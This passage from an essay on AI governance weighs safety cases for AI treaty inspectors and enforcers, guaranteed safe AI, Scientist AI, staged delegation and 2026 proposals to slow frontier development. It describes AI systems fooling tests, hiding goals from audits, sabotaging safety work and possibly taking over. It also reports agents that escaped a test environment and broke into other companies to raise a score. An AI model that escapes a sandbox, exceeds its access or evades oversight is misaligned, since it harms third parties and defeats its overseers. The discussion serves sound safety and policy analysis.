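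A safety case can also rest on what an AI cannot do. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) examines whether Claude Mythos Preview could reason without writing its thoughts down, keep secrets, or act carefully and decisively. A model that can't do these things would struggle to carry out a hidden plan, whatever its goals. This argument gets weaker as models improve, so the jump from six minutes of unwritten mathematics to 40 is directly relevant. In *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, Korbak and colleagues (2025) propose a third approach, in which a team builds models designed to leak data and uses the results to argue that the safeguards would stop a real model from doing so.

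### A safety case for an AI inspector

Take the treaty that allows a vaccine plant to grow no more than ten litres of a listed pathogen. The two states want to use an AI inspector's verdicts to decide which plants human inspectors should visit. A safety case for that use might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The AI finds at least 95% of violations | It finds all 60 violations that experts hid in realistic records | A government may hide violations better than the experts did |
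| It has no aim that competes with giving a correct verdict | Blind audits with full access, probes, and a search of its training data | The audits may miss a hidden loyalty to one state |
| It works as well in real inspections as in tests | Testers plant violations in the records of real plants without warning | The AI may notice which violations are planted |
| A wrong verdict does limited harm | Humans visit before any penalty, and also visit some cleared plants at random | Governments may cut the random visits because they rarely find anything |

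The number 60 comes from the 3/n rule, since 3/60 is 5%. The verdicts are reliable only if the first three claims are all true. If each has a 95% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is about 86%. The fourth claim is meant to cover the other 14% of cases, in which at least one of the three is false.

An AI inspector is easier to test than most AI systems because a test can be almost identical to the job. If any inspection might contain a planted violation, an AI that always suspects a test has a reason to do every inspection properly. The Lance Armstrong problem therefore helps the testers here, and the 96% figure is much less alarming. The King Lear problem hardly arises if the AI never gains any power and technicians wipe its memory after each inspection.

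The weakest part of the case is probably the assumption that planted violations resemble real ones. A government hiding a weapons programme would have years to prepare and an intelligence service to help. Suppose the AI finds 95% of the violations that experts plant but only 45% of a government's. A 45% detection rate is slightly too low to deter cheating in the original restraint game, though it would be enough if a heavy penalty reliably followed detection. The states could strengthen this part of the case by having their own intelligence officers plant the violations and paying them a bonus for each one the AI misses.

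### What would an enforcer need?

The case for trusting an AI enforcer would have to be much stronger, but much less evidence would be available to support it. Nobody has a set of correct answers for how much hardship a violation deserves, so the AI's judgments couldn't be checked against one. Human visits would also no longer limit the harm from its mistakes, because an enforcer that closes ports or disables weapons plants acts before anyone can visit and correct it.

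Suppose an enforcer would make ten decisions a year that could start a war, over 50 years, and the states would accept a 1% chance that at least one of the 500 went catastrophically wrong. Each decision could then have at most about a 1 in 50,000 chance of failure. To show this from behavior alone, testers would need to put the enforcer through about 150,000 realistic crises without a failure, and it would have to be unable to tell them from real ones.

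The states could start the enforcer with minor powers and add more as it did well. They would learn a lot about how it used each power, and they could stop if something went wrong. But at some point they would have to give it a power they could not take back. The earlier steps would not show what it would do then, because it might have behaved well only while it was supervised.

The case would therefore have to rest mainly on interpretability and audits, or on formal proofs about parts of the system. Current interpretability methods can detect when a model identifies a situation as a possible test, but they can't establish all of the model's goals. Current audits sometimes miss goals that researchers deliberately planted in the model. These two methods can support a case for trusting an AI inspector whose mistakes people can catch, but they fall far short of the evidence needed to trust an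 AI enforcer with its own weapons.

Rival states would also have to agree on who checks the case. METR drafted its own summary of Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved it. A state whose ports the AI could close would want its own experts to run the tests, with access to the model's weights and training data. That request is reasonable if the AI is a shared inspector, but if it is an enforcer, granting that access could mean giving a rival a copy of the most powerful system in the world.

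## Can the system be designed so that less trust is needed?

Nobody can yet produce the evidence that would justify trusting an AI enforcer with its own weapons. Developers could instead design a system whose safety depends less on the goals of any AI inside it. They could divide the work among limited services, require a proof before an output takes effect, build an AI that only answers questions, or hand over authority in small steps. All of these designs still require people to trust something, and most make the system less capable.

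### Services instead of one agent

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that superintelligent abilities needn't belong to a single agent with goals of its own. Developers could build a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded task such as translating a text or designing an engine. Some services would build new ones, so the collection could eventually cover almost any task. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services.

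A government worried about pandemics might use one service to design air filters, another to forecast how a virus would spread and a third to translate a draft treaty. The translation service could be better than any human translator and still have no reason to seek control of laboratories. Officials could ask competing services to criticise the results, and would decide what to do with them.

Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, had already described a way to make specialists that know very little outside their own field. (MDL stands for minimum description length, a measure of how compactly something can be written down.) It works like this:

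1. Developers start with a powerful AI that they don't understand, and have it build the smallest system that can still learn new subjects.
2. Making the system small removes stored knowledge. It should also remove plans for the outside world, because such plans take up space and a general learner doesn't need them.
3. Developers teach each copy of the small learner one subject and record everything they put in.
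4. They regularly return each specialist to a saved earlier state, so that it doesn't accumulate information from its tasks.
5. They connect several specialists to solve problems too broad for one.

A specialist AI trained without any Russian text might still design an excellent aircraft, but it can't write to a Russian general, because nobody can guess a language's vocabulary from first principles.

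The developers would have to trust their record of what the specialist had learned and their judgment of what else it could work out. Drexler admits that this judgment may be extraordinarily hard when the specialist has some everyday knowledge of the world. He also assumes that AI becomes able to improve itself before it becomes a dangerous agent, or that developers can go back to a harmless earlier version and start again.

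Restricting a specialist system's knowledge also limits what it can do. A system trained without any information about politics could design vaccines, but mediation requires an understanding of the governments involved, and inspection requires the ability to recognise a false invoice. Developers trained the strongest models of 2026 on enormous amounts of text about nearly everything, which is the opposite of what Drexler proposed.

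### When services add up to an agent

Suppose a company connects a planning service to a service that controls laboratory robots. A short program gets the planner's best next step towards some goal, sends it to the robots, returns the result to the planner and repeats. The combined system pursues a goal even though neither service has one of its own. Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a trivial loop is enough to turn any AI offered as a mere tool into an agent.

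Drexler warned in 2015 that safe components might form risky systems, and in 2019 he listed the conditions for avoiding agent-like behavior as a subject for further study. *The Open Agency Model* later proposed organising AI systems as "open agencies", whose parts and roles people can see. It would keep planning, decisions, execution, reporting and auditing separate. In the laboratory, several planners would propose steps, a person would choose one, the robots would carry it out, and an independent auditor would check the result.

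This works only while somebody keeps the roles apart. A person who approves every step slows down robots that could take a thousand steps an hour, so a company racing its competitors has a reason to remove that person. Drexler also thinks collusion between AI systems is easy to disrupt, but agents in Vaid's experiments copied a teammate's cheating without needing a secret agreement.

### Requiring a proof

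Another design puts a check between the AI and the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of such systems, which have three parts:

- A world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs would affect the world.
- A safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier, which provides a guarantee, such as a proof, that an output meets the specification according to the world model.

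The AI that proposes the output can be as hard to understand as today's models, because nothing it proposes takes effect without the verifier's approval. People have to trust the three parts instead of the AI's aims.

Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but once engineers had a better theory, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

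The world model can include uncertainty, using probabilities where people know the odds and a range of possibilities where they don't. The verifier must show that the output is acceptable under every possibility in that range.

The model itself may still be wrong, and that matters more the longer the AI runs. If the chance of an error in the model is at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step is one day and ε is 1 in 10,000, this minimum is about 96% for one year, 69% for ten years and less than 0.1% for the 200 years of Goertzel's AI Nanny. One remedy is to give the AI a fixed term, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again.

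### A rule for DNA orders

One of the paper's examples is a system that approves DNA synthesis. Suppose an AI designs a DNA sequence for a new vaccine and sends it to a machine that makes DNA. The world model describes how sequences can cause disease. The specification requires the risk of harmful use to be below a conservative limit, such as one in a million. The verifier checks a proof that this sequence meets the limit, and the machine makes the DNA only if the proof is valid.

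How hard this is depends on what the rule covers.

| Rule | What the world model must describe | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Make only sequences on an approved list | The machine, and almost no biology | Every new sequence has to wait for approval |
| Refuse anything that could help a virus enter human cells | How viral proteins interact with proteins on human cells | It blocks some useful gene therapies and misses other kinds of harm |
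| Refuse anything that could harm people | Everything a sequence could do to a human body | Nobody can build the model |

The cell-entry rule comes from *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) by Ammann, one of the paper's co-authors. To show that a virus can't infect people, the verifier would check whether any protein in the virus could interact with any protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in. It wouldn't have to predict how ill anyone would become. If the virus had 10 proteins and human cells had 3,000 kinds of surface protein (both numbers are invented), the verifier would need to check 30,000 pairs, each involving a tiny patch of membrane.

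Ammann would then prepare antibodies against the proteins that could help a virus get in, and refuse to make a protein only if no antibody can neutralise it. This would let through more useful medicines, though Ammann concedes that the whole scheme is too hard for current technology.

The cell-entry rule would still miss a sequence that encodes a poison. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, adds that someone could insert a harmful sequence directly into human cells with CRISPR, a gene-editing tool. Even a flawless proof would not rule out either harm, because the specification doesn't cover them.

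In the comments under Ammann's reply, Omohundro defends the approved list. He says he never wanted a machine to work out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would decide that, and the proof would show only that no AI could make the machine produce a sequence that isn't on the list. This is much more feasible, but people would have to trust the board.

### Do the proofs apply to the real world?

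Dickson objects that a proof is about a mathematical description, which may not fit the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers proved that its software wouldn't fail because of internal bugs, but not that the rover would land safely. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore cut the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

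Dickson also doubts that anyone can model the most serious threats. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds thinks the three-part design only moves the problem to the world model, since somebody still has to show that the model matches the world.

Ammann replies that a model can be reliable without being exact. A model that correctly predicts a tank will stay below 50 degrees is useful even if it can't predict the exact temperature. Similarly, the cell-entry rule doesn't require simulating a whole body.

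Ammann also wants a monitor to compare the model's predictions with events, and to hand control to a simpler system if they diverge. Having a simpler system to fall back on can also make the proof easier, because nobody has to prove that the AI's whole plan is safe. For example, a chemical plant run by an AI might also have a plain, well-understood controller. The verifier checks whether that controller could still make the plant safe after the AI's next couple of moves. If it couldn't, the plain controller takes over immediately.

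Hatfield-Dodds replied in the comments that such monitoring would be pointless if people had a guarantee. He also called the proposal "vaporware", meaning a product that exists only in announcements. The complaint about monitoring is unfair, because the guarantee always depends on a model and monitoring tests that model. But the critics were right that, as of January 2025, nobody had given a compelling demonstration.

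Ammann's reply is most convincing about the method's limits. Guaranteed safe AI suits fields that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but is a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular people do. That excludes most of a mediator's work and an enforcer's hardest decisions, because nobody has a reliable model of how a frightened government will react.

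Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that some of the limits are fundamental. Having an AI verify the meaning of its own output is NP-complete even in simplified forms, so no known method is fast in every case. Engineers can often avoid the hard cases by building machines that are easy to verify, but they can't redesign a government to be easy to verify.

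Proofs are much better suited to locks on dangerous equipment. Two rival states could both check a proof that a DNA synthesizer refuses to make any sequence outside an approved list, without trusting each other or the AI that wrote the proof. They would still have to confirm that the machine in the laboratory is the one the proof describes, and that nobody has tampered with its chips.

### Can AI write the proofs?

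Writing the proofs used to be a serious obstacle, because verifying even fairly simple software took experts a lot of work. AI is making this much easier. Ammann noted in a January 2025 reply that language models' success rate on miniF2F, a set of mathematics problems that require computer-checkable proofs, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. Omohundro predicted in the comments that AI able to prove theorems and write verified software would soon be powerful and widely available.

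Nobody has to trust the AI that writes such a proof. The program that checks it can be a few hundred lines long, and it rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. An AI with bad aims could refuse to help, but it couldn't get a false theorem past a sound checker.

A rule for DNA is harder to specify than a theorem, which mathematicians can usually state exactly and agree on. If the specification forbids only the exact sequences on a list of pathogens, an AI could change one letter of a listed virus and easily prove that its order complies. Dickson argued in 2024 that AI would probably help with proving, but that many of the greatest difficulties lay in modelling and specification. For example, a proof checker can't detect that a biologist measured the wrong protein.

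The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, has changed its plans as AI has improved. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he cancelled a competition to develop specialised AI for this work because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills soon anyway. ARIA moved the competition's £18 million to tools for modelling and verification. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 thesis for the programme, notes that as proving scales up, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so part of the programme helps people write and audit those.

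### The open agency architecture

Dalrymple originally had a much larger purpose in mind. Writing as davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, he asked in 2022 how an AI system could ethically help to end the acute risk period without creating worse dangers of its own. His answer was to apply the three parts to the world as a whole:

1. AI services help scientists build a world model that covers the most important dangers and that people can understand.
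2. Other services help representatives of different groups express what they want in the model's language.
3. An AI searches for plans, while a verified simulator looks for ways in which each plan could go wrong.
4. A program chooses a compromise that nobody could improve for one group without making it worse for another.
5. The representatives compare the compromise with what would happen otherwise, and decide together whether to use it.
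6. The plan runs for a limited time, perhaps some decades, while researchers work on a more ambitious form of alignment.

Such a system could be nearly as powerful as a guardian AI. People would have to trust the world model, the specification and the representatives' decision-making process.

Davidad argued that if any of his technical assumptions failed, people would find out before they launched the system, and the result would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is the most doubtful part of his proposal, because although people would notice an unfinished proof, they might not notice a danger missing from the world model. One commenter pointed out that an AI capable of finding the plan could also exploit any gap in the theorem. Another suggested practising on much simpler simulated worlds first, and Davidad agreed.

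The plan also needed a coalition willing to use it. Dalrymple marked the draft as largely outdated in 2024, when ARIA's programme replaced it. The programme first aimed to build consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers. These can show rivals that a system obeys a rule, but the rivals must first agree to use them. By May 2026, Ammann considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, and the programme had turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. One of its leading ideas was a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and water systems.

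### An AI that only answers questions

Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and another co-author of the 2024 paper, would prefer not to build an agent. His Scientist AI would form theories to explain data, estimate how likely each one is, and use them to answer questions. It would have no goals for the world and take no actions. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an early version, in which a neural network learns to estimate the probability of each theory given the data. More training should bring the estimates closer to the correct values.

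A Scientist AI could guard other AI systems. Suppose an agent tries to order a DNA sequence, and the Scientist AI has three theories about it (the numbers are invented). The most likely, at 94%, is that the sequence is harmless. The second, at 5%, is that it has a 1% chance of causing an outbreak, and the third, at 1%, is that it has a 30% chance. The average risk is 0.05 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.35%. A system that used only the most likely theory would report no risk, but a guard that used the average and had a limit of one in a million would refuse the order.

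The operators would have to trust that one of the theories is close to the truth, and that training has produced an honest predictor. If human judges rewarded its answers, the predictor might learn to give answers they liked, as a reward-seeking model does. It would also have to treat an agent's claim that "everything is simulated" as text the agent wrote, not as a fact. Otherwise it could make the same mistake as the monitor that flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions.

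Hatfield-Dodds's loop is a problem here too. Someone could repeatedly ask the Scientist AI which action is most likely to achieve a goal, and have a robot carry out each answer. Whether the system stays non-agentic therefore depends partly on who can use it and how.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues published a fuller design for a Scientist AI, and Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation, to develop it. To guard against an agent, a Scientist AI would probably have to understand the agent's plans about as well as the agent does. Agents have become far more capable since 2025, which makes this harder. If a Scientist AI can still do it, it could advise negotiators or check an inspector's conclusions. It couldn't close a laboratory, so an enforcer would still need an agent or human officers for that.

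### Giving authority in steps

People can combine any of these designs with staged delegation, in which an AI gets more authority only after it has done well with less. A country might introduce an AI that screens DNA orders like this:

| Stage | What the AI does | How people can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives an opinion that has no effect | They compare it with their own decisions |
| 2 | Recommends approving or refusing each order | An officer makes every decision |
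| 3 | Holds suspicious orders for two days | An officer can release them |
| 4 | Approves and refuses orders | A laboratory can appeal against a refusal |
| 5 | Shuts down laboratories it considers dangerous | Possibly nobody can act in time |

Many of the AI's mistakes do little harm if its actions can be reversed. If it wrongly holds 1% of 10,000 harmless orders in a year, 100 laboratories lose two days each. They will complain, so the officers will soon know the error rate. But suppose ten dangerous orders also arrive and the AI approves five of them. Those approvals are hard to reverse once the DNA has shipped, and nobody will complain about them, so they may go unnoticed for years. The AI's false alarms will therefore be much easier to detect than its misses, unless testers regularly plant dangerous orders.

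Even an accurate track record may not predict how a system will perform when the stakes are higher. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car that has covered a million miles without a test driver intervening. That record suggests a low failure rate, but only in the same conditions. If human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, the record no longer applies.

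The DNA screener's conditions would change even more. A government might spend years trying to fool the AI once the AI's approval is all it needs to obtain a weapon, whereas nobody would do so while the AI's opinion has no effect. If the AI misses one dangerous design in 1,000, an attacker who can try 1,000 unrelated designs on a stolen copy has a 63% chance of finding at least one that passes. The AI's own incentives may also change, since a misaligned AI has more to gain from misconduct if it can shut down laboratories than if it can only give advice.

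The record also covers only one version of the AI. If developers replace the model every few months, each new version should go back to an earlier stage, which is slow and expensive. A country that feels threatened will want to skip that step.

Ammann's chemical plant example also suggests that people should extend the AI's authority only while they could still take over its work. For DNA orders, this means giving human screeners a random share every week to keep them in practice, even if the AI is better at the job. An enforcer strong enough to defeat every army would fail this condition from the start, however good its record.

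## Can AI help in time to control AI itself?

Giving an AI authority in small steps takes years, and the race to build superintelligence may not leave enough time. AI mediators and inspectors might help slow the race, since the race is a restraint game like the others. But the plan is partly circular, because an AI that can broker and police a limit on AI development may arrive only when AI can already cause a catastrophe. That AI would probably also come from one of the companies it had to inspect.

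### Getting the protective tools first

Forethought argues in *AI Tools for Existential Security* that people have some influence over which AI abilities arrive first. This argument is about the order of different uses of AI, whereas Bostrom's 2003 argument was about the order of two technologies. Suppose AI will be able to run dangerous research by itself in 24 months and reliably check compliance with a treaty in 26 (both numbers are invented). Speeding up work on treaty checking by three months would make it available one month before AI could run the dangerous research. Three months would hardly matter for most technologies, but AI can change a lot in that time.

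Forethought doesn't expect anyone to bring an important application forward by decades, because businesses eventually build whatever is valuable. For the most profitable uses, the gain might be only weeks or a few months. It could be many months or even years for tools that are harder to sell, which probably include arms inspectors. Forethought suggests four ways to speed up a particular tool:

- Collect specialised training data and write good tests. For an inspector, this could mean thousands of production records with known violations.
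- Build software around existing models that helps them do the task better. The next generation of models may make it obsolete, but it could still help during a critical period.
- Persuade companies and governments to give protective work more computing power, which matters more as AI does more of the research.
- Remove obstacles to using the tool, for example by making it easier to operate or preparing institutions to adopt it.

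A group can do most of this without others' agreement, whereas delaying a dangerous ability may require a consensus. In 2025 Forethought suggested that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on these tools.

It also considers whether such work could speed up AI in general. If the inspector arrives three months sooner but the dangerous ability arrives six weeks sooner, the inspector is still two weeks late, and everyone has less time to prepare. The work has to bring the protective tool forward by more than it brings the danger forward, and the difference must be at least the original gap between them. A collection of faked vaccine records probably does little to help anyone build a stronger model. Software that lets agents work unsupervised for weeks is much riskier, because AI developers could use it to speed up their own research.

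### Carlsmith's sweet spot

In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith describes the problem as two feedback loops. In one, better AI speeds up research into still better AI. In the other, AI that people can already use safely helps them make the next systems safe, judge the risks, and hold back when necessary. The second loop must either keep up with the first or restrain it.

The first loop is already running. Quartz (2026) reports that Claude accounts for more than 80% of code contributions at Anthropic. In a survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that AI assistance roughly quadrupled their output.

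Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", in which AI can greatly improve safety but can't disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. This requires the threshold *u*, at which AI becomes useful enough, to be below *d*, at which it becomes dangerous. Precautions such as better cybersecurity could raise *d*, and AI could help with them. The sweet spot may begin earlier for coordination than for alignment research. Carlsmith isn't confident that there will be one, or that it would last long enough to be useful.

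If the sweet spot does exist, it may be the best time to slow down. Suppose the world can manage only six months of restraint, and that people make one unit of safety progress a month alone and five with AI's help. Restraint before the sweet spot would yield 6 units, while restraint during it would yield 30. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar argument for slowing down now in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He says a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could now greatly reduce those risks.

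Waiting for the best moment is risky, because restraint may be harder by then. If an early slowdown would certainly hold and a later one would hold with probability *q*, the later one yields more progress on average when 30*q* is greater than 6, that is, when *q* is above 20%. But this calculation leaves out the damage if the later slowdown fails and developers pass straight through the sweet spot. Carlsmith himself doubts that the amount of restraint available is fixed. An early slowdown could give governments practice and make the next one easier, and he thinks people are right to distrust a developer who races to the brink of danger and promises to stop at the last second.

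He lists three fundamental objections to relying on AI for safety work. People may be unable to tell good safety work from bad, a misaligned AI may sabotage it, and an AI capable enough to help may also be capable enough to take over. The first two are more serious for alignment research than for diplomacy. A government can read a draft treaty before signing it, but a flaw in an alignment method might show up only when a powerful AI exploited it.

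MIRI's leaders are much less hopeful. According to Carlsmith, in early 2024 they thought humanity shouldn't try to solve alignment at its present level of intelligence, but should first enhance human minds, which would take a long global pause. A commenter under Carlsmith's essay raised a different problem. Each developer has its own limit on how capable an AI it can use safely, and humanity's survival depends on all of them staying within their limits, so one careful company in its sweet spot doesn't protect anyone from a careless rival.

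### Agreeing to stop first

A treaty could avoid the circularity if its inspectors relied on checks that people can already make, such as interviews with staff and visits to data centres. MIRI's draft treaty to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence takes this approach. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes it as a limit on the computing power developers may use to train an AI. The conditions for ending it include a consensus that alignment methods work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring.

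Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also wants restraint first. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

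His main reason is that making superintelligence safe may take many years, and the American lead is much shorter. Finke puts it at around seven months. If China kept its present pace, a three-month pause would use up less than half of that lead, so the United States could pause first and still be ahead, but it would fall behind if it paused alone for ten years.

Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can make it safe. Lifland and Amodei disagree most about how far safety research is behind. Better tools and a modest slowdown could be enough if the research needs only a few more months, but only an international agreement would provide enough time if it needs ten years. Nobody can reliably tell which is closer to the truth.

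### How would a halt end?

Even governments that wanted a halt would have to decide when to lift it. Finke examined eight comparable arrangements, including nuclear, naval and environmental treaties, and found that none set specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. Their exit clauses mainly deal with a country that wants to leave early. The United States used one to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many other members still don't recognise the withdrawal.

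Finke judges possible conditions by how accurately they track the danger, how easily everyone can check them, how much freedom they leave to governments, and whether they have worked before. No single condition does well on everything:

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Anyone can check it | AI may still be unsafe, and developers can prepare to race when the limit ends |
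| No serious AI incidents | Governments can use existing ways of measuring harm | Someone who wants to keep the limits can cause an incident, and safe weak systems reveal little about strong ones |
| Approval by a council of experts | It comes closest to measuring the danger | Governments may disagree with the council about which risks matter |
| A joint global AI project | Its members no longer have to race each other | It needs extraordinary cooperation and could become very powerful |

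He recommends a five-year agreement that creates an organisation to propose the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members hadn't agreed on those conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could withdraw because of extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about that long, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started building one.

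This plan sensibly postpones a question that nobody can answer yet, but it favors any member who wants the limits to end, because that member could reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. The limit would also weaken with time. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given result every year, after five years a developer could do within the limit what would have taken 32 times the limit at the start. Finke acknowledges that a fixed limit wouldn't stop progress.

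### What developers have proposed

The restraint game between AI companies became much more visible in 2026. In June, Anthropic warned in its report *When AI Builds Itself* that within two years AI might be able to design and train its own successors. According to Quartz, the company said that a credible slowdown would require several leading laboratories in different countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had.

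In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Axios reports that OpenAI paused its model training as a result. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research.

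In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures on the letter. An earlier count put the signers at about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, but the signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. The letter asked only for the ability to carry out a slowdown, not for a slowdown itself, which probably made it easier to sign. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that it played down the danger, since some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilization above 90%.

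Amodei went further in September and called for an actual slowdown. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for American legislation:

1. Companies must assess the risks of their leading models.
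2. Outside organisations must test and audit those models.
3. Independent evaluators must work inside the companies, with about the same access as employees.
4. A company must wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to improve the next one.
5. The government must be able to block training or release if the risk is unacceptable.

The fourth principle is a direct attempt to slow Carlsmith's first feedback loop. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version voluntarily and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Lifland used a forecasting model to estimate how much time such measures would gain.

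| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| A 60- to 90-day wait for every improved model, from January 2027 | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all office work |
| A 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days until dangerous abilities arrive |

These forecasts are uncertain, and Lifland thinks the last one is slightly too low. They still show that delaying one stage of development does little, because a company can continue the rest of its research in the meantime. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day promise absurdly small. Even if six more generations of models came between the start of runaway progress and a critical level of capability, the six waits would total only 84 days.

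A few months could change whether a dangerous ability or the ability to control it arrives first. If a treaty inspector would otherwise arrive four months after the danger, delaying the danger by two months and developing the inspector two months sooner would make them arrive together. But such a small delay would barely help if alignment needs another decade.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, but the rules don't work for the many small custom models businesses now use. His concern about costs is reasonable, and a law could exempt small models. But safety advocates reply that some of these are dangerous too, especially if users can download them and remove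 their safeguards.

### Voluntary promises and slow laws

On 29 September, the main American AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has since given the leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. An auditor could expose a company that broke its promises, but hiring one doesn't limit how fast the company can develop AI.

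Congress is considering stronger rules. Hashim and colleagues compare three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. One, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also let regulators limit how quickly a company's AI improves or how many resources go into developing it. The draft has one Republican backer. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the president, who prefers light regulation, could veto any AI law.

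Most of the draft's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law, though the government could order emergency halts almost immediately. If it became law in January 2027, the limits on pace could begin in July 2028, a month after the end of the two-year period in which Anthropic thought AI might start building its own successors. In September 2026, Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

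Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Slow adoption can delay harm as well as protection. A company that wants to replace its accountants with AI has to reorganise its work, which gives society time to adjust. But a laboratory can put a new model to work on AI research within days, while governments must negotiate and ratify a treaty before they can install an AI inspector to monitor it. If the inspector were ready a month before the danger but governments took a year to adopt it, it would come into use 11 months too late.

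Carlsmith also worries that AI will be able to automate AI research long before it can help much with safety. One reason this might happen is that many AI research tasks, such as making a program run faster, have results that are easier to check than whether a treaty is wise. AI may therefore become good at speeding up its own development before it becomes a good mediator. This makes Forethought's fourth method, preparing institutions to use a tool, more important than it looks.

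### Are the tools missing, or the will?

The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" say that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of AI. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, reports that Sacks disagrees and replied that companies can slow down without the government's permission. In the restraint game, both could be describing the same behavior. A company would keep training if it wanted everyone to slow down but couldn't check whether its rivals had. It would also keep training if it preferred winning to any joint slowdown, but then better inspection would not change its decision.

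A public call for restraint doesn't show which kind of company is making it, because both kinds have reasons to do so. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public, at a valuation near $1 trillion, days before its June report. The timing shows how easily a rival could interpret a sincere warning as a business strategy, though it doesn't prove anything about Anthropic's motives.

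How parties use the tools they already have is better evidence of their willingness to coordinate. Outside auditors need no new technology, so a company that hasn't hired one by 31 December can't blame a lack of technology. Meeting the deadline would be weaker evidence of goodwill, since hiring an auditor costs a rich company very little. A company could also promise to limit the computing power it uses for AI research if named rivals accept the same limit and the same inspectors. It would lose nothing if they refused. Competition law may forbid such a deal, which would be a fair excuse for not offering one, and Amodei says that some forms of coordination will need government support. If a government removed that obstacle and the companies still made no offers, a lack of will would be the more likely explanation.

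The United States and China seem to lack both the will to control AI together and the means to verify compliance. Verification methods for secret AI models are immature, but states could begin with simpler checks. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the Trump administration has argued that international governance would hold America back against China, though this position may be softening. The White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This is only a modest sign of will, because a hotline doesn't require either country to give anything up.

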